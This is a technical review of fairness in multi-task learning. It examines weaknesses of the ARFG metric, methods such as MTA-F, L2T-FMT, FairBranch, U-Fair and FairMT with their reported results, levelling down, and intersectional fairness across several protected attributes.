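Because of the same property, ARFG can fail to show that a task got worse. In the CelebA results above, the average gap over the two tasks rose from 14.3 to 14.9 points, but ARFG is (1.0478 + 0.9461)/2, or about 0.997, which implies that joint training made the model very slightly fairer. In a more extreme case, one gap could grow from 20 to 30 points while another shrank from 2 points to 1, and ARFG would be exactly 1.

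ARFG also doesn't show which group a gap harms, because the gap is an absolute value. A model that wrongly flagged men 5 points more often than women would get the same score as one that wrongly flagged women 5 points more often than men. ARFG can't detect levelling down either. Publishing each task's ratio beside the average would show how the tasks differ, and publishing each group's rates would show which group a gap harms and whether levelling down occurred.

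When the single-task gap is close to zero, a small change in it can produce a very large ratio. In later experiments, Wang and colleagues ran each method 20,000 times on each of three datasets and reported one point from each trade-off curve. Plain joint training on German credit data had an average relative fairness gap (ARFG) of 0.13, which would mean it had removed 87 per cent of the gap. But the joint model's two gaps were 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points, and the test set had only 200 people, so one changed prediction moves the smaller gender group's false-positive rate by at least a percentage point.

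In the same experiments on Adult, the reported run of plain joint training had an ARFG of 0.34 and an ARE of 1.10, whereas the equally weighted models in the table work out at 1.06 and 0.99. So joint training without any fairness treatment can leave gaps slightly wider than separate training does, or about two-thirds narrower with 10 per cent more error. Part of the difference probably comes from selection, since Wang and colleagues drew the curve from test results. Another likely reason is that a model that makes fewer positive predictions has fewer false positives in both groups and therefore a smaller gap. This can't be checked from the published tables, which give the gaps but not each group's rates.

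Another fairness score has a related weakness. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies individual fairness, the idea that similar cases should get similar predictions. Its score compares predictions across tasks rather than between demographic groups, and counts only differences larger than a tolerance. Researchers often derive the tolerance from distances in each model's representation, so a model that spreads its representations further apart gets a looser tolerance and looks fairer. Ding and colleagues found that this can change which model ranks first, and recommend one fixed tolerance for all models. On clinical data, with the tolerance fixed, some methods designed only to balance tasks had less bias than the paper's own fairness method. ARFG likewise needs a fixed baseline, because scores divided by different single-task baselines aren't comparable.

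### Later comparisons

In *FairBranch*, Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with many more tasks. "Negative transfer" is when a task loses accuracy because it shares a model with others. Roy and colleagues coined "bias transfer" for when a task's fairness gap is wider in the joint model than in a single-task one. They used two US census datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and two versions of CelebA, one with 17 tasks and gender as the sensitive attribute and the other with 31 tasks and age.

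Four of the methods that Roy and colleagues tested aim only for accuracy, either by grouping related tasks or by removing conflicts between gradients. Across four setups, joint training with these methods raised average accuracy in 12 of 16 cases. The researchers also computed two fairness measures for each case, the true-positive-rate gap and an equalized-odds score, and 31 of these 32 averages got worse. The largest increase in unfairness was 4.0 points, on census data, from a method that also raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

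This supports the capital-gains result with evidence from many more tasks, but that evidence has weaknesses. Roy and colleagues were comparing these methods with one of their own, and their table doesn't show how much the results varied over repeated runs. Several of the increases are under half a point. The 32 averages share data and baselines, so they are not 32 independent confirmations. All four methods are also more elaborate than the plain weighted sum that Wang and colleagues used.

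In *U-Fair* (2025), a study of depression detection, joint training generally beat single-task training on one dataset. Reweighting the tasks then raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82 but worsened all four fairness scores, which the study links to the fairness-accuracy trade-off. On a second dataset, single-task training did better. The study suggests that the joint model relied on the easier tasks and neglected the rest.

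Hu and colleagues found wide fairness gaps in joint models trained only for accuracy. On 29 CelebA tasks, MGDA had an accuracy of 87.7 per cent and an equalized-odds gap between men and women of 22.5 points. GradNorm, a method that adjusts task weights to balance the gradients, was less accurate (84.8 per cent) but had a smaller gap (19.4 points). On EmotioNet, a dataset of facial expressions, GradNorm was again less accurate than MGDA (78.4 against 81.3 per cent), but its gap by age was wider (21.4 points against 19.1). A method's accuracy was not a reliable guide to its gaps. Hu and colleagues did not report single-task models for comparison, so it is unclear how much of any gap came from training the tasks together.

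Fairness on one task doesn't guarantee fairness on another. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the results of two groups of agents trained to run forwards and backwards. A method designed to limit the gap between the groups on a single task often had a much larger fairness violation on the other task, even when the experimenters alternated which task the limit applied to during training.

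### Why sharing might change the gaps

One explanation is that the tasks compete for limited room in the shared encoder. Li and Oymak (2023) proved in *On the Fairness of Multitask Representation Learning* that this can happen in a simple linear model. In their model, the majority tasks all depend on one set of features, and the minority tasks depend on a set that doesn't overlap with it. "Majority" and "minority" refer to numbers of tasks, not of people.

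Suppose there are 100 majority tasks and 10 minority tasks, and each group needs its own eight features. If the encoder has room for only eight, it gets the best average score by learning the majority's features. When the tasks use their features evenly, by the theorem the majority's error (above the unavoidable noise) is at most 0.1 and the minority's is at least 0.9, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The average over all 110 tasks still looks good. In Li and Oymak's simulations of this case, the minority's error stayed above 1 however much data they added. With room for 16 features, the minority tasks did as well as when trained without the majority.

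Extra model capacity may not be enough when data is limited. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (2026) analyses how accurately a model can learn shared features and finds that one used only weakly across the tasks can become a bottleneck, even when the others are easy to learn.

Neither paper proves that these results apply to demographic groups. If recognising a smile on an older woman's face depends on features that few tasks or examples use, joint training might learn those features poorly in the same way. The experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this idea only partly. The largest relative change came from the Adult model, whose shared layer had just 64 units. But the CelebA encoder was ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, and two yes-or-no labels are very unlikely to have used up its capacity. A simple test would be to repeat the Adult experiment with larger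 encoders. If the 0.77-point increase in the gap disappeared, limited capacity would be a good explanation.

Correlated labels could also widen a gap. Suppose that high earners are more likely to have capital gains and that more of the recorded high earners are men. The income task then trains the encoder to represent features such as occupation and weekly hours, which differ between men and women. The capital-gains head then uses those features and wrongly predicts capital gains for more men than women. Overall accuracy can still improve, because the features are informative on average. This would explain the Adult result, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

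Roy and colleagues counted how often the gradients of two losses pulled the shared parameters in opposite directions. During training with a fairness loss for each task, "Attractive" had few accuracy conflicts with the other CelebA tasks but many fairness conflicts. Learning to predict attractiveness apparently helped the other tasks' accuracy but hurt their fairness. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly with the number of tasks, since 17 tasks with two losses each have 561 pairs of losses.

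Roy and colleagues hypothesize that fairness conflicts cause bias transfer, and the tasks in their own model that still suffered from it are consistent with that. But a model trained only for accuracy has no fairness losses to conflict, so their measurements do more to explain why it is hard to make several tasks fair together than why fairness gaps widen without fairness training.

Hu and colleagues attribute the unfairness to the task heads. Even if developers train the encoder to hide group membership, a trace usually remains, and each head can amplify it. If a number in the representation differs by only 0.01 between men and women, it still has a large effect on a prediction when the head multiplies it by 100. When Hu and colleagues changed their training method to take the heads into account, both accuracy and fairness improved on a pair of facial-expression tasks. This supports their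 explanation only indirectly, because the change also affected how the method balanced the tasks. A more direct test would be to freeze the encoder, retrain only the heads, and measure how much of the fairness gap returns.

### When joint training narrows the gaps

The additional task does not need human labels. *Multi-Task Learning with Self-Supervised Objectives can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* adds a self-supervised task, such as filling in hidden words, whose answers come from the data itself. On text and image datasets, this improved accuracy for the worst-off group by as much as about 4 per cent on average over ordinary training, without using group labels. The gain depended on regularizing the shared representation (restricting it during training), so adding a task may not be enough by itself. A self-supervised task also avoids labels that reflect the labellers' opinions, such as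 "Attractive".

Joint training also helped in *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026), which studies content moderation when annotators from different demographic groups disagree. Two of its jointly trained variants had the smallest gap in recall (the true-positive rate) between the best-served and worst-served groups. The approach still reduced the gap when the system detected which group a post was about instead of relying on human annotations.

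Sharing a representation across tasks can carry fairness over to new tasks. *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (2019) trained a linear representation on several tasks under a fairness constraint and found that models built on it for new tasks were also fair and accurate.

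## How can fairness be built into a multi-task model?

A developer can make a single-task model fairer by adding a fairness penalty to its loss. The plain extension to several tasks gives each task its own penalty, and Wang and colleagues use it as their baseline. The model minimizes the sum, over all tasks, of

w × (accuracy loss + λ × fairness loss),

where each task has its own w and λ. The weight w sets how much the task matters relative to the others, and λ sets how much fairness matters relative to accuracy on that task. T tasks therefore need 2T weights, which is four for two tasks and 80 for all 40 CelebA labels. With that many weights, a full sweep soon becomes impractical.

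Wang and colleagues want equal false-positive rates across groups, so they compute each task's fairness loss only on its negative examples (people whose true answer is no). They tried three versions of the loss: the correlation between a person's group and the model's score, the distance between the two groups' score distributions, and the gap in their false-positive rates.

MTA-F, L2T-FMT, FairBranch, a method based on Wasserstein barycentres, U-Fair and FairMT either repair this baseline or offer an alternative to it. Their original papers report measurements of accuracy and fairness but not privacy. All six need people's sensitive attributes, although MTA-F can work when developers know them for only some training examples.

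### Splitting the penalty between the encoder and the heads

In the baseline, each task's fairness penalty trains both that task's head and the shared encoder. Wang and colleagues consider this a poor use of the model's capacity. For example, if a model predicts "Smiling" and "Attractive", a face that annotators labelled attractive but not smiling is a negative example only for "Smiling", so it matters only to the fairness of that task. The baseline still uses it to adjust the shared encoder.

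Wang and colleagues' own method, MTA-F (multi-task-aware fairness treatment), splits each task's penalty as follows.

1. Compute the penalty on all of the task's negative examples.
2. Compute it again on the examples that are negative for this task and positive for every other task. Use this part to train only the task's head.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, and use the difference to train only the encoder.

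If the penalty is 0.10 for all unsmiling faces and 0.04 for the unsmiling faces labelled attractive, the "Smiling" head trains on 0.04 and the encoder on the remaining 0.06. Each head handles unfairness specific to its task, while the encoder handles unfairness that the tasks share. MTA-F adds a weight for each task to set how strongly the head's part counts, so it has 3T weights for T tasks, compared with 2T in the baseline.

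Because of the subtraction, the encoder can reduce the difference either by narrowing the overall gap or by widening the gap among unsmiling faces labelled attractive. The head is trained to narrow the second gap, so the two parts of the model can work against each other.

Wang and colleagues tested MTA-F on three datasets with two tasks each and gender as the sensitive attribute. The Adult census tasks were income and capital gains. The German credit tasks were whether a loan was good and whether it was above 2,000. The law school tasks were passing the bar exam and having high first-year grades. ARFG and ARE are the average fairness gap and average error, both relative to untreated single-task models, so lower is better for both.

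| Dataset | Score | Plain joint training | Penalty per task | MTA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ARFG | 0.3444 | 0.0871 | 0.0437 |
| Adult | ARE | 1.1040 | 1.1032 | 1.0820 |
| German credit | ARFG | 0.1336 | 0.0999 | 0.0364 |
| German credit | ARE | 0.8367 | 0.8356 | 0.8264 |
| Law school | ARFG | 0.3497 | 0.1126 | 0.0310 |
| Law school | ARE | 0.9778 | 0.9864 | 0.9731 |

MTA-F had the best score in every row, but on Adult and the law school data the ordinary penalty achieved most of the improvement. On Adult, the penalty narrowed the income gap from 7.2 to 1.9 percentage points, and MTA-F narrowed it to 0.8. On the law school data, nearly all the change came from the bar exam task, where the gap was 5.0 points with plain joint training, 1.2 with the penalty and 0.2 with MTA-F. The gap for grades was below 0.1 points throughout.

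The German credit results are unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' figures for the individual tasks, the ordinary penalty widens the loan gap from 1.5 to 8.8 points, which is incompatible with the fall in that penalty's average relative fairness gap (ARFG).

### Choosing accuracy or fairness at each step

MTA-F becomes harder to use as the number of tasks grows. Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning*, point out that there may be no examples that are negative for one task and positive for all the others. Without such examples, the heads get no fairness training. If labels were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of examples would qualify for a given task when there are two tasks, but only one in 131,072 would when there are 17. That is about one photograph in CelebA's training set of 162,770.

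Their method, L2T-FMT, removes λ. At each round of training, every task uses either its accuracy loss or its fairness loss, never a mixture. That leaves T weights, one per task, and GradNorm sets them automatically during training. A second neural network, the teacher, chooses the loss:

1. For each task, the teacher estimates how much the model would benefit from training on accuracy and from training on fairness, and selects the loss with the higher estimate.
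2. The multi-task model, called the student, trains on the selected losses.
3. The algorithm measures the student's new accuracy and fairness, turns them into a reward, and updates the teacher by reinforcement learning (training by reward).

The reward is the smaller of two relative improvements, one in accuracy and one in fairness, each measured against the best value so far, so it is positive only if both improve. Suppose a task's best accuracy is 0.80 and its lowest fairness violation is 0.10, which makes its best fairness 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the next round gives an accuracy of 0.82 and a violation of 0.13, accuracy has improved by 0.02/0.80 = 0.025, but fairness has changed by −0.03/0.90 = −0.033, so the reward is −0.033.

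The fairness loss takes the loss of whichever group the model predicts worse, once among positive examples and once among negative ones, and adds the two. Making the better-served group's predictions worse doesn't reduce it.

Roy and Ntoutsi tested the method on US census data with five tasks and on two versions of CelebA. They scored each joint model relative to single-task models also trained for fairness, so their scores can't be compared with ARFG's. Unfairness is the sum of the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps. Lower is better for unfairness, and higher is better for accuracy. The greedy variant has no teacher and trains each task on whichever loss is currently larger.

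| Dataset | Score | Plain joint training | MTA-F | Greedy variant | L2T-FMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 5 tasks | Unfairness | 2.38 | 3.52 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| Census, 5 tasks | Accuracy | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| CelebA by gender, 17 tasks | Unfairness | 2.72 | 2.29 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| CelebA by gender, 17 tasks | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CelebA by age, 31 tasks | Unfairness | 2.61 | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
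| CelebA by age, 31 tasks | Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

L2T-FMT was the fairest joint model on all three datasets, but every unfairness score was above 1, so 17 separate fair models would still give fairer predictions. On every dataset, the greedy variant alone achieved at least three-quarters of L2T-FMT's gain in fairness over plain joint training. On CelebA, the teacher mainly improved accuracy. L2T-FMT scored 0.97 and 0.95 on the two versions of the dataset, while the greedy variant scored 0.86 on both.

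In Roy and Ntoutsi's tests on census data, MTA-F did worse than no fairness treatment, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. Wang and colleagues tested it on two tasks and measured only false positives. Roy and Ntoutsi also had to tune many more weights for MTA-F than for their own method, so it is hard to tell whether the method itself or the tuning caused the poor result.

Neither CelebA test covers the hardest labels. Roy and Ntoutsi dropped labels that were too rare in one group, such as "Mustache", which applies to only three women in the dataset.

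### Separating tasks that conflict

FairBranch, by Roy and colleagues, starts training with one encoder that all the tasks share. Working down from the top layer, the algorithm compares the parameters of the task heads, pairs tasks whose parameters are similar enough, and gives each pair its own copy of the layer below. A task without a match gets its own copy. The algorithm repeats this one layer at a time, so the top of the encoder becomes a tree while all the tasks still share the lower layers.

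Roy and colleagues argue that tasks with similar parameters also have similar accuracy gradients, so they can share a layer without harming each other. Their proof assumes convex losses, so the claim is only a plausible rule of thumb for deep networks.

Two tasks on the same branch may still have conflicting fairness gradients. Suppose these are (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Their dot product is negative (−1), so a step against one task's gradient worsens the other's fairness. FairBranch removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which gives (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 2). Stepping against their sum, (0.8, 2.4), reduces both fairness losses. FairBranch makes this correction only within branches, so it needs far fewer comparisons than checking every pair of tasks.

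FairBranch also switches off a task's fairness loss whenever it conflicts with the accuracy loss in that task's own head. It therefore mostly makes fairness improvements that don't lower the task's accuracy. This suits a developer who wants to keep accuracy high, but one willing to give up two points of accuracy for a much smaller fairness gap would need a different method.

### Adjusting the scores after training

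Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters*, leave the model alone and adjust its scores afterwards. Their goal is a strict form of demographic parity in which the groups have the same distribution of scores, so approval rates are equal wherever the lender sets the cut-off. (A Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions, here the groups' distributions of scores.)

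For each person, the method finds their rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores, weighted by group size. The order of people within each group stays the same. Suppose an applicant from group B scores 0.50, higher than 80 per cent of group B, and an applicant at the same rank in group A scores 0.70. If the groups are equal in size, both applicants get 0.60. If group A has 80 per cent of the population, both get 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, so the smaller group's scores change more.

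Because the method works on finished scores, it suits any task weights and needs no retraining. It requires each person's group at prediction time and a separate sample of people, which can be unlabeled, to estimate the distributions.

The first test used census records of 58,650 Californians, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness was measured by comparing the shares of men and women who fell below each score and taking the largest difference. For income predictions, the adjustment reduced this difference from 0.109 to 0.018 and raised the mean squared error from 0.548 to 0.558. A separate income model with no fairness treatment had an error of 0.559, so the joint model's gain in accuracy roughly offset the accuracy lost to the adjustment. The adjusted joint model had a larger advantage when income labels were scarce. With 95 per cent of them missing, its error was 0.687, against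 0.738 for the separate model.

Predictive performance fell more on COMPAS, the reoffending data, with race as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness fell from 0.289 to about 0.05 on both tasks. AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, fell from 0.742 to 0.727 for any reoffending and from 0.686 to 0.649 for violent reoffending.

The method treats each task separately, so it can miss unfairness in how the predictions combine. Suppose a lender offers a loan and a credit card, and approves half the men and half the women for each. Each task then satisfies demographic parity, even if the same men get both products and no woman does. A penalty applied to each task separately would miss this too. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier suggest extending the method to fairness across all the tasks at once, though they doubt this has such a simple solution.

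Roy and colleagues compared the barycentre method and L2T-FMT with FairBranch on the same data. The table shows the average change from single-task models, in percentage points. A positive change means higher accuracy but a worse equalized-odds score.

| Dataset | Measure | FairBranch | L2T-FMT | Barycentre method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 2018 to 2019 | Accuracy | +3.6 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| Census, 2018 to 2019 | Equalized odds | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
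| Census, 2019 to 2021 | Accuracy | +3.2 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Census, 2019 to 2021 | Equalized odds | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| CelebA by gender | Accuracy | +3.6 | −2.2 | −5.1 |
| CelebA by gender | Equalized odds | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| CelebA by age | Accuracy | +0.6 | −2.0 | −8.0 |
| CelebA by age | Equalized odds | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

FairBranch was the most accurate of the three methods in every row. Its fairness was about the same as that of single-task models, as expected, since it switches off fairness training when that training reduces accuracy. The three methods' fairness differed by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

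The comparison puts the barycentre method at a disadvantage because the method aims for demographic parity rather than equalized odds. Its accuracy losses on CelebA still illustrate a drawback of demographic parity. Some labels are probably much more common in one group than the other, so forcing equal rates of positive predictions causes mistakes.

### Giving each group its own task weights

*U-Fair* detects depression with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight items such as poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. The model uses audio, video and text to predict a person's score on each item, from 0 to 3, and adds up the scores to decide whether the person is depressed. Each item is a task, and gender is the sensitive attribute.

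An earlier method gives each task a number σ, which represents how uncertain its predictions are, and learns it during training. The task then contributes

loss/σ² + log σ

to the total. A large σ reduces the weight of a task that is hard to predict, and log σ stops the model from ignoring every task by making σ enormous. U-Fair learns a separate σ for women and men on each item, so it has 16 weights, and nobody has to tune them by hand.

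It is not obvious why this should help. If an item is harder to predict for women, U-Fair gives women's errors on that item less weight, because for a fixed loss the best σ² is twice the loss, so the weight 1/σ² halves when the loss doubles. Many other fairness methods instead give more weight to the group that the model serves worse. The learned weights did differ by gender. On the DAIC-WOZ dataset, the weight for tiredness was 0.82 for women and 0.68 for men.

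The fairness scores are women's rate divided by men's, so 1 is ideal. This table shows the results on DAIC-WOZ.

| Measure | Plain joint training | One σ per task | U-Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| F1-score | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Positive predictions | 0.86 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| True-positive rate | 0.78 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Equalized odds | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

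U-Fair was two points less accurate than the model with one σ per task, but it did better on all four fairness scores. Despite its lower accuracy, U-Fair was probably the more useful detector, because its F1-score rose from 0.29 to 0.54. The F1-score combines the share of depressed people a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

U-Fair wasn't fairer than plain joint training on every measure. Its true-positive rate was 46 per cent higher for women than for men, whereas with plain joint training it was 22 per cent lower. On the other dataset, E-DAIC, accuracy rose from 0.87 to 0.90 and the equalized-odds ratio improved from 8.21 to 5.00, which is still very unequal. U-Fair did not significantly improve the Pareto front, according to the paper.

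### Why fairness penalties level down

A penalty on the gap between two groups shrinks whether the worse-served group's results improve or the better-served group's results decline. For the lender that approves 80 per cent of the good borrowers in group A and 70 per cent of those in group B, a one-point fall for group A reduces the gap as much as a one-point rise for group B. Training will tend to produce whichever change reduces accuracy less.

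Levelling down, by refusing six of group A's good borrowers, lowers the lender's accuracy by three points. Levelling up means approving four more good borrowers from group B. The lender can't identify them perfectly, so it will also approve some people who default. If it approves two defaulters for every extra good borrower, accuracy falls by two points, which is less than levelling down would lose. If it approves three, accuracy falls by four points, which is more. A penalty is therefore most likely to level down when the model is bad at telling good and bad cases apart in the worse-served group.

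Methods that hide group membership from the model can make its predictions worse for every group. For example, removing a feature that reveals someone's sex may also remove information that helps to predict the label. Hu and colleagues, who developed FairMT, criticize such methods for this.

Levelling down is sometimes unavoidable. If a college has 50 places, one group can gain places only if another loses them. But a depression detector or a face-attribute model has no such limit, and making it worse for men does not improve it for women.

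### Penalizing only the groups that lag behind

For each task, FairMT sets as targets the highest true-positive rate and the lowest false-positive rate of any group, and penalizes only the groups that fall short. For the lender, the targets are 80 per cent and 5 per cent. Group B's true-positive rate is 0.10 too low, and group A's false-positive rate is 0.15 too high. FairMT squares the largest shortfall of each kind and averages the squares, which gives a violation of (0.0100 + 0.0225)/2 = 0.01625.

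With two groups, the shortfall equals the ordinary gap, but training uses it differently. If training treats the target as fixed, it can reduce the penalty only by improving the lagging group. If training could also move the target, lowering the better group would reduce the penalty just as well, as it does with the ordinary gap. Even a fixed target can fall between batches, because FairMT recomputes it for each batch of examples. If the best group gets worse for some other reason, the target drops too.

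The rule also treats every false positive as a harm, although a false positive benefits a loan applicant.

FairMT next decides how much each task's violation counts. A simple average would let many fair tasks hide one very unfair task. FairMT instead chooses weights that add up to 1 and maximize

(sum of weight × violation) − (μ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The first part puts more weight on the worst task, and the second spreads the weight out. In the solution, each task's weight is its violation divided by μ, minus a number τ, or zero if the result is negative. τ is the same for every task and is chosen so that the weights add up to 1.

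Suppose three tasks have violations of 0.09, 0.04 and 0, and μ is 0.1. Dividing by μ gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0. Subtracting τ = 0.15 and setting negative results to zero gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A smaller μ shifts weight toward the worst task, which gets all of it at μ = 0.03. At μ = 1 the weights are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, which is close to a simple average. Violations are squared gaps, so a task whose gaps are twice as wide has four times the violation. Violations of 0.09 and 0.04 correspond to gaps of 30 and 20 points.

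FairMT caps the weighted total of the fairness violations. The penalty's strength grows while the total is above the cap and shrinks towards zero once it is below. To balance the tasks' accuracy, FairMT uses a version of MGDA, an algorithm that looks for a single update that improves every loss. FairMT estimates the conflicts between tasks from the weights in their heads, which takes much less computation than running a backward pass for every task. It can also handle tasks that predict a number, and data in which each example has labels for only some of the tasks.

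Hu and colleagues tested FairMT on 29 CelebA tasks. The table gives accuracy and the equalized-odds gap, both in per cent. LNL and UFaTE are existing fairness methods that weren't designed for multi-task models. Hu and colleagues also built two hybrids for comparison. MGDA-Mean caps the average gap over the tasks, and MGDA-UFaTE adds UFaTE's fairness penalty to MGDA.

| Method | Accuracy, age test | Gap by age | Accuracy, gender test | Gap by gender |
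|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 87.7 | 11.4 | 87.7 | 22.5 |
| LNL | 80.8 | 7.8 | 79.7 | 13.6 |
| UFaTE | 76.4 | 6.8 | 75.4 | 12.2 |
| MGDA-Mean | 76.9 | 7.7 | 74.6 | 17.8 |
| MGDA-UFaTE | 78.6 | 6.8 | 77.8 | 12.6 |
| FairMT | 88.4 | 3.4 | 88.1 | 6.4 |

FairMT had the smallest gaps between groups and the highest accuracy in both tests. The other fairness methods also reduced the gaps, but their accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower than MGDA's. FairMT's overall accuracy rose while its gaps shrank, so it is unlikely to have reduced them much by worsening results for better-off groups. Each group's own rates would show whether it did, but the main results give only overall accuracy and gaps.

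On other data, FairMT was sometimes slightly less accurate than MGDA. With race as the sensitive attribute, its accuracy at classifying facial expressions was 59.4 per cent against MGDA's 59.5. With religion as the attribute, its accuracy on a set of online comments was 83.8 per cent against 84.1. The largest loss was on predicting how toxic a comment is, again with religion as the attribute, where FairMT scored 71.1 for agreement with the true ratings and MGDA scored 72.0. In all three cases FairMT's equalized-odds gap was much narrower than MGDA's, so most people who care about fairness would accept the loss. The proportional difference was smallest in the toxicity test, where FairMT's gap was 19.9 points and MGDA's was 35.3. FairMT had a wider equalized-odds gap than UFaTE once, when predicting the emotion in a face with age as the attribute (9.6 points against 8.6), but UFaTE's predictions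 were much less accurate.

The main weakness in the evidence for FairMT is the choice of methods it was compared with. Hu and colleagues say they built the hybrids because no comparable method existed, but MTA-F, L2T-FMT and FairBranch had all appeared by 2023, and their main comparison includes none of them. The hybrids may also be weak baselines. Adding a cap on the average gap to MGDA lowered its accuracy on CelebA by 11 to 13 points, whereas in Wang and colleagues' tests an ordinary fairness penalty for each task hardly changed the error. Those tests covered only two tasks, so the comparison is loose, but FairMT probably beats a well-tuned penalty by less than it beats the hybrids.

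## What happens when several demographic attributes must be protected at once?

FairMT narrowed the gaps by age and by gender on CelebA, but in separate tests, so the results don't show how well it serves older women. A model can have no gap by sex and no gap by race and still treat Black women much worse than white women. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups and approves them at these rates.

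| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can have a demographic-parity gap of zero by sex and by race while approving 40 per cent of Black women and 60 per cent of both white women and Black men. Each group's rate is an average over its subgroups, so the higher rate for white women offsets the lower rate for Black women in the overall rate for women.

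Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that gives positive predictions only to Black men and white women, and to everyone in those two groups. The gap in positive prediction rates is zero between races and between genders, but 100 percentage points between some subgroups defined by both. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar violations after ordinary training on real data.

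If all four subgroups defined by sex and race had the same approval rate, the gaps by sex and by race would also be zero, because a group's rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates of its subgroups.

Researchers call fairness between subgroups defined by several attributes intersectional fairness. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, trace the idea to third-wave feminism, which holds that civil rights and feminism should be considered together. The usual measure is the largest difference in rates between any two subgroups. Chen and colleagues, who compared 11 fairness methods with the Fairea baseline, give an example in which the rates are 50 per cent for white men, 40 for non-white men, 30 for white women and 20 for non-white women, a subgroup gap of 30 points. If the subgroups are equal in size, the gap is 20 points by sex and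 10 by race, so either figure alone understates the disadvantage of non-white women.

Foulds and colleagues instead use a ratio, in a measure they call differential fairness. The ratio between any two subgroups' rates must be at most e^ε. This resembles the rule for differential privacy, but here ε measures unfairness. In the example the ratio is 2.5, so ε is about 0.92.

### Repairing one attribute at a time

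Chen and colleagues tested how improving fairness for one attribute affects fairness for another. Their five datasets were the Adult census data, COMPAS, a credit-card default dataset and two on healthcare use. Each has two sensitive attributes, sex and age in the credit-card data and sex and race in the other four. They trained logistic regression, support vector machine, random forest and neural network models, each for a single task, and measured accuracy and fairness but not privacy.

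On average, the 11 methods made the model less fair on the other attribute in 57.5 per cent of scenarios, where a scenario is one combination of dataset, attribute, model and fairness measure. The worst method did so in 88.3 per cent. The average is weak evidence of harm, because a method with no real effect on the other attribute would still make fairness on it slightly worse about half the time by chance. The decline was both large and statistically significant in 29.1 per cent of scenarios, which is better evidence. Most of this harm came from a few methods. Three caused such declines in more than 60 per cent of scenarios, while five did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

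Reject option classification, one of the harmful methods, changes only uncertain decisions, approving more people from the disadvantaged group and refusing more from the advantaged one. In the 50-40-30-20 example, a lender using it to help women might find that its uncertain cases are mostly white women and non-white men. If it approves ten more white women and refuses ten more non-white men out of 100 each, the approval rates become 50% for white men, 30% for non-white men, 40% for white women and 20% for non-white women. The gap by sex falls from 20 points to 10, but the gap by race rises from 10 to 20. The subgroup gap is still 30 points because the rates for white men and non-white women have not changed.

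Chen and colleagues expected less harm when the two attributes are positively correlated, meaning that people advantaged by one tend to be advantaged by the other. If the attributes coincided perfectly, repairing fairness for one would repair it for both. Across ten dataset-attribute pairs, harm tended to be less frequent when the attributes were more positively correlated (a correlation of −0.64). The methods harmed fairness for the other attribute in about 80 per cent of scenarios in the credit-card data, where the attributes had the most negative correlation, compared with about 37 per cent on COMPAS.

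This evidence is weak because the ten pairs come from only five datasets and the attributes were almost uncorrelated in all of them (−0.07 to 0.10). Something other than correlation must also matter, because the two healthcare datasets had nearly identical correlations, but the methods did harm in about 69 per cent of scenarios on one and 50 per cent on the other.

### Protecting both attributes together

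When Chen and colleagues applied the methods to both attributes at once, the results were better. Three methods narrowed the subgroup gap in at least 90 per cent of scenarios:

- MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with models trained for fairness on each attribute.
- FairMask replaces the sensitive attributes in new records with guesses based on the other features.
- Reweighting gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight in training.

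On average, these methods removed only 20 to 35 per cent of the subgroup gap, depending on the method and the fairness measure. Reject option classification narrowed the gap in 6.7 per cent of scenarios.

Protecting a second attribute hardly affected accuracy, which fell by an average of 2.1 per cent across all 11 methods with one attribute and 2.4 per cent with two. The fall in the F1-score roughly doubled, from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, but about 70 per cent of the extra fall came from one method, Prejudice Remover. Without it, the falls were 0.6 per cent with one attribute and 0.9 per cent with two. Protecting a second attribute therefore doesn't necessarily reduce performance much further, though the methods beat the Fairea baseline in only about half of two-attribute cases.

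### Training on the subgroups directly

Kearns and colleagues train a classifier by alternating between two algorithms. One searches for the subgroup with the largest gap in false-positive rate, weighted by the subgroup's size, and the other trains a classifier to correct the violations found so far. On crime data with 18 protected attributes, this approximately equalized false-positive rates across a very large family of subgroups while keeping useful accuracy. They also proved that finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in general, so in practice the search uses heuristics that could miss it.

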